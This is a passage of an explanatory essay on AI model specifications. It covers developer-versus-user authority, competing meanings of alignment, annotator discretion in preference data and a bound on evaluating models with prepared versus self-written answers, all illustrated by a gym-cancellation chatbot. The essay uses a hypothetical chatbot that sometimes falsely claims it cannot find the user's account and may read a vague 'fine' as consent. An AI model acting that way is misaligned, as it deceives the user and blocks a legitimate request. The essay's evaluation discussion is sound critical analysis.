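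OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. It wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working on a task alone should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. This roughly matches the trade-off between asking and guessing, since side effects such as deleted files may be impossible to undo.

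Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should attend to people's deeper interests as well as their intentions. The constitution therefore covers more of Gabriel's list and is more open to the charge of paternalism.

Suppose Martin sends his request to the gym's own chatbot, which runs on an OpenAI model. The gym has told it to offer members a discount before cancelling anything. The gym is the developer, so its instruction outranks Martin's, and the chatbot offers him the discount, which seems harmless. But if the gym has told it never to cancel a membership, that instruction also outranks Martin's request, unless one of OpenAI's own rules protects him. He may not know that the gym gave the chatbot any instructions.

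OpenAI defends giving businesses this much freedom by saying that those that restrict their users too much will be less competitive. This is a decent argument when customers are choosing a product, but a poor one in Martin's case, because he is trying to leave and the gym has little to lose by annoying him.

His wife has no level of authority, because she isn't part of the conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or also find ways to include other people's preferences and well-being. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) show in *Position* that the answer affects whether a system counts as "aligned". Some researchers use the word for a system that reliably does what its developers intend. Others judge a system by its effects on society, so they could call a recommender system misaligned even if it did exactly what its designers wanted.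 Still others worry mainly about a future system that takes control.

These aims can conflict. Getting a model to make fewer false statements serves the first two groups, but Jha and colleagues point out that the third may object because this also makes the model more capable.

OpenAI's models don't always follow its rules, which are set out in the Model Spec. In 2026, OpenAI reported compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also revises the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update that August covered several topics, including relationships with teenage users and how to handle false premises. The listed changes did not include the order of authority.

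### Principles that need interpreting

The Model Spec covers how a model should interpret its instructions, but the Spec itself consists of instructions, which also have to be interpreted. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes this point using hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation that gave Lieber's treatise its title. A principle can be clear and still leave open which facts matter, how broadly it applies and how much weight it has against another principle. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" don't determine what the gym's chatbot should do when a man with a weak heart wants to stop exercising.

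Razeghi relies on a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues of the data that developers use to train models. Each item is a pair of answers and a label saying which is better. The study sorted the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** the relevant principles all favour the same answer.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle decides the matter.

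A large share of the pairs fell under conflict or indifference, where annotators had to use their own judgment. The label records only which answer the annotator chose, so later readers of the data can't tell whether the annotator preferred honesty to kindness or just liked the shorter answer. A company could therefore publish a list of principles while its annotators made many of the real decisions.

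Razeghi goes too far in calling every one of these labels a small act of interpretation. Wittgenstein objected to the idea that following a rule always takes an interpretation, and his objection applies here too. The consensus cases suggest that the principles sometimes do settle which label to give. Buyl and colleagues found annotators disagreeing even in these cases, but Razeghi himself thinks they were more likely misreading or ignoring the principles. His argument doesn't need the stronger claim, since conflict and indifference among the principles are common enough.

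He would keep this discretion. He compares it to a judge's, which is acceptable when the judge gives reasons that others can review, and he wants AI systems or the people training them to keep a similar record of why they put one principle above another.

His other conclusion is about testing. Many tests use answers that somebody prepared in advance, but a model interprets its principles in the answers it writes itself, including when it decides to ask a question or refuse. Razeghi gives a limit on how far the two kinds of test can differ:

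|*R*(own answers) − *R*(prepared answers)| ≤ 2 × *L* × *TV*

Each *R* is the average badness of a set of answers, and *L* is the worst score an answer can get. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets are. It is 0 if the model gives the same mix of answers as the test and 1 if the two sets share no answers.

Suppose the test of the gym's chatbot contains two prepared replies to Martin, equally often. One cancels his membership and the other offers him a discount first, and both count as fine, with a badness of 0. When the chatbot writes its own replies, it gives each of these 35% of the time. The other 30% of the time it claims that it can't find his account, which has the maximum badness of 1. The average badness is 0 on the prepared replies and 0.3 on its own. Here *TV* is 0.3, so the formula allows a difference of up to 0.6. (When badness can't be negative,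 as here, half that limit would do.)

The formula proves only that the difference must be small when the two sets of answers are similar, not that it must be large when they aren't. Also, as Razeghi defines it, the score on prepared answers would be the same for every model, since neither the answers nor their badness depends on the model. A real test might have the model choose among the prepared answers, which the formula doesn't cover.

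The practical advice is sound without it. To discover that the chatbot sometimes pretends to have lost Martin's account, a tester has to ask it to cancel a membership many times and read what it writes. A choice between two prepared replies could not reveal this. Razeghi adds that such testing matters even more in a long conversation, where each reply affects how the model interprets the next message. If the chatbot has persuaded Martin to consider the discount, it may interpret his next "fine" as a yes.
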